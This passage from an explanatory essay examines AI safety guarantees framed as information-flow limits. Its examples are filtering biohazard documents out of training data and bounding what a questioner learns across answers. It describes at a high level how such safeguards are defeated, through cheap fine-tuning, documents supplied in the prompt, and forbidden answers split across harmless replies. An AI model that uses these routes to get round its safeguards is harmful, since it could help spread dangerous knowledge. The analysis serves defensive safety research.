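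The software also never receives the intention itself. Suppose two managers both write "cancel Friday's meeting", but one means the staff meeting and the other means a call with a client. If the agent has no other information that distinguishes them, it must behave with the same probabilities in both cases. If it cancels only the staff meeting with probability p, it does what the first manager wants with probability p and what the second wants with probability at most 1 − p. No agent can therefore guarantee each manager more than a 50% chance of getting what they meant. The agent could ask which meeting they mean, but the answer may also be ambiguous.

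### Removing hazardous training data

A developer can turn part of the requirement about mass harm into an information-flow property by filtering documents that teach dangerous knowledge out of the training data. A document that the training program never receives can't influence the model. If someone rewrites the document and the filter still removes it, the training data stays the same, so noninterference holds exactly and without added noise.

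O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how much protection filtering the training data provides. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Another language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A weaker version passed flagged documents in the final stage to a trained classifier, which put many of them back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

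The test consisted of questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. A model could guess many answers without reading the questions (the longest option was right 46% of the time), so the researchers used two stricter versions. One left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other scored each possible answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model on both versions, and on the second they performed at chance. Their general knowledge showed no decline.

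The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the relevant papers. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge at all.

This is a large improvement over other safeguards but still a small obstacle. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable text. Getting that text may be the main obstacle, as O'Brien and colleagues had already suggested, because the datasets and tests they took theirs from cost more than $200,000 to make.

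Supplying a document in the prompt gave the filtered models hazardous information without fine-tuning. They did well on 1,000 questions accompanied by the abstract of a relevant paper, because they could read the answer there. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of hazardous topics, and it prevented the models from using the abstracts in this way. No combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents. The noninterference guarantee held throughout these experiments, but it covers only the documents that the filter removed from training, and the attacks supplied the same information through fine-tuning or the prompt.

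The filter's labels can also be wrong. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine, which they used as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their classifier flagged tokens with medical content, although the aim was to remove whatever makes a model better at medicine. The two can differ, as when GPT-2 learned some French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase.

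Even with imperfect labels, token filtering raised a 1.8-billion-weight model's error on medical text to that of a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation. The effect grew with model size, but Rathi and Radford warn that much more capable models might learn from the few examples that a filter misses.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a step that pushes the model to predict medical text badly while it learns from the filtered data. A model with one billion weights then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model on medical text as it did after filtering alone. This makes the knowledge harder to restore, but the experiments don't establish a minimum effort that every possible attack would require.

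### Limiting what a questioner learns

Semantic censorship misses a forbidden answer split across several harmless outputs. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by limiting what a questioner can learn from a model over many answers, rather than by removing documents from what goes into the model.

Let A be the set of forbidden answers to a harmful question. Let p(a) be the probability that the questioner gives to an answer a before the conversation, and p(a | h) the probability after seeing the replies h. Glukhov and colleagues define the leakage as the average, over all the replies the model might give, of

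Σ p(a | h) × log₂( p(a | h) / p(a) ),

where the sum runs over the answers in A. (Base 2 gives the result in bits.) For example, if a question has four equally likely answers, one of them forbidden, and the replies make the questioner certain of the forbidden one, the leakage is log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2 bits. Becoming certain of a permitted answer doesn't count.

The guarantee is that the leakage is at most ε for any k questions and for every questioner whose starting beliefs are on a stated list. This ε measures bits of information and is not the ε of differential privacy. If each reply on its own leaks at most ε, then k replies together leak at most

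k × ε + a term for the dependence between replies.

The extra term disappears if, for instance, the true answer to the harmful question completely determines every reply.

To enforce the limit, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response. Let L be the most that any single reply could leak. The system gives the model's reply with probability

t = min(ε / L, 1)

and otherwise returns nothing. If an empty reply is worthless, the system's usefulness falls to a fraction t of what it was, for honest users as well as malicious ones.

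Under this rule, the system may answer very few questions. Suppose a reply can leak 2 bits and the provider wants to limit ten replies to 0.1 bits in total. Ignoring the extra term, each reply may leak 0.01 bits, so t = 0.01 / 2 and the system answers only 0.5% of the questions to which it applies the rule. The limit also applies only to the average leak, so if any single reply gives away the whole answer, a questioner with ten attempts still gets it about 5% of the time. That risk may be acceptable for a minor secret, but not for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

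A more selective mechanism could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that every mechanism with this guarantee limits what honest users can learn. An honest user can learn more than ε only if she and the malicious user want to know different things, or if the replies make a malicious user more confident of permitted answers. If a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker need the same fact, the limit applies equally to both.

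Like DP-SGD, the method adds randomness in proportion to a worst case. DP-SGD limits its worst case by clipping every gradient to a fixed maximum length, but there is no known way to limit what a sentence teaches its reader. To find L, the provider must therefore know how every possible reply would change a questioner's beliefs about every forbidden answer.

L also depends on what the questioner already knows. Someone who goes from giving the right answer a one-in-a-million probability to being certain of it gains about 20 bits, and the gain grows without limit as the starting probability approaches zero. The provider therefore has to restrict which starting beliefs the guarantee covers. Differential privacy needs no such restriction because it limits only the effect of one record and does not require, as Dalenius did, that people learn nothing new.

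### Harm with a source and harm without one

How well these conversions work depends on q, the probability that a model trained without the hazardous source would produce the harmful output. Removing the source completely reduces the probability only to q. If the source stays in the training data with a differential-privacy guarantee, the probability is at most e^ε × q + δ.

A private phone number is close to the ideal case. If its ten digits are random, a model that has never seen the number guesses it with probability q of about one in ten billion per attempt. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model can still generate a number that was removed from its training data. But for random digits, q is so small that removal protects the number very well, provided the developer finds every copy.

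Dangerous conclusions can follow from harmless material. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with tigers. Suppose a developer wants a model to know nothing about tigers and removes every mention of them. The model still knows about cats, size and stripes, so a user can define a tiger as a big striped cat and ask about that. The developer could remove mentions of stripes as well, but then the model couldn't describe a zebra. Similarly, a model that knows enough chemistry to be useful may be able to work out a dangerous reaction that no remaining document describes.

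A model can learn a fact that no single training document contains, so there is no document to remove. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that language models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased. Deleting any one flip changes almost nothing, and differential privacy is designed to preserve such patterns.

The protein models trained by Maiwald and colleagues show both effects. The labels were unusually clear, because a public database records which proteins come from viruses. Maiwald and colleagues removed all of these proteins from the training data and trained models of increasing size. On predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models gained only 36% as much from the increase in size as unfiltered models did, though the margin of error was wide (13% to 60%). But the filtered models still improved, without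 having seen any protein labeled as viral. A filter can thus widen the gap between filtered and unfiltered models while q rises with the filtered model's ability.

Many harms fall between these extremes. Bogen and colleagues give the example of removing Spiderman from an image generator. Deleting only the official pictures would leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes, but deleting everything related to comics, spiders and red and blue clothing would remove much more than Spiderman. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise a similar reason why filtering worked for biology but had given mixed results for toxic language. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can produce toxic language without any specialised knowledge.

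### Four questions about a new safety property

Before trying to prove that a system has some safety property, a developer can ask:

1. **Which input should have limited influence?** The system must actually receive it, as text, a file or a record.
2. **Who is the observer?** This determines which outputs and actions count.
3. **Which changes to the input should make little or no difference?** Someone must be able to specify them without saying which outputs are good.
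4. **Who assigns the labels?** They should be able to do so from something like the sender or the storage location, without interpreting the content.

If all four questions have clear answers, the property limits influence, and a wrapper may be able to enforce it. The system would have to rely on judgement wherever a question has no clear answer.

| Property | Input | Observer | Permitted change | Who assigns the labels |
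|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training protects each patient | One patient's notes | Anyone with the weights | Adding or removing the notes | The clinic, from the name on each note |
| Strangers can't direct the agent | A stranger's email | Anyone affected by the agent's actions | Any change to the text | The mail software, from the sender |
| Hazardous papers don't teach the model | Papers the filter removes | Anyone with the weights | Any rewriting that the filter still catches | A filter that estimates the topic |
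| The model resists sycophancy | The user's opinion | The user | Any opinion that contains no evidence | Someone who can tell evidence from pressure |
| The model is honest | What the model believes | The listener | None, because the answer should change | Nobody can do so reliably |
| The agent does what the user intends | The user's intention | The user | None, because the action should change | Only the user, and the software never receives it |

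Suppose a school wants a tutoring model not to reveal next week's exam. The input is the exam file, the observers are the pupils, and the teacher who uploads the file labels it. The permitted change is to replace the file with any other exam. The school can get a guarantee by keeping the file out of every conversation with pupils, though the tutor may still predict some of the questions from the syllabus.

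If the school also wants the tutor never to discourage a struggling pupil, the test fails at the first question. Useful feedback has to depend on the pupil's work, and almost any true remark about that work could be discouraging if the tutor puts it badly. The school can test for this and train the tutor to be kinder, but it can't use labels on the inputs to identify which remarks will discourage a pupil.
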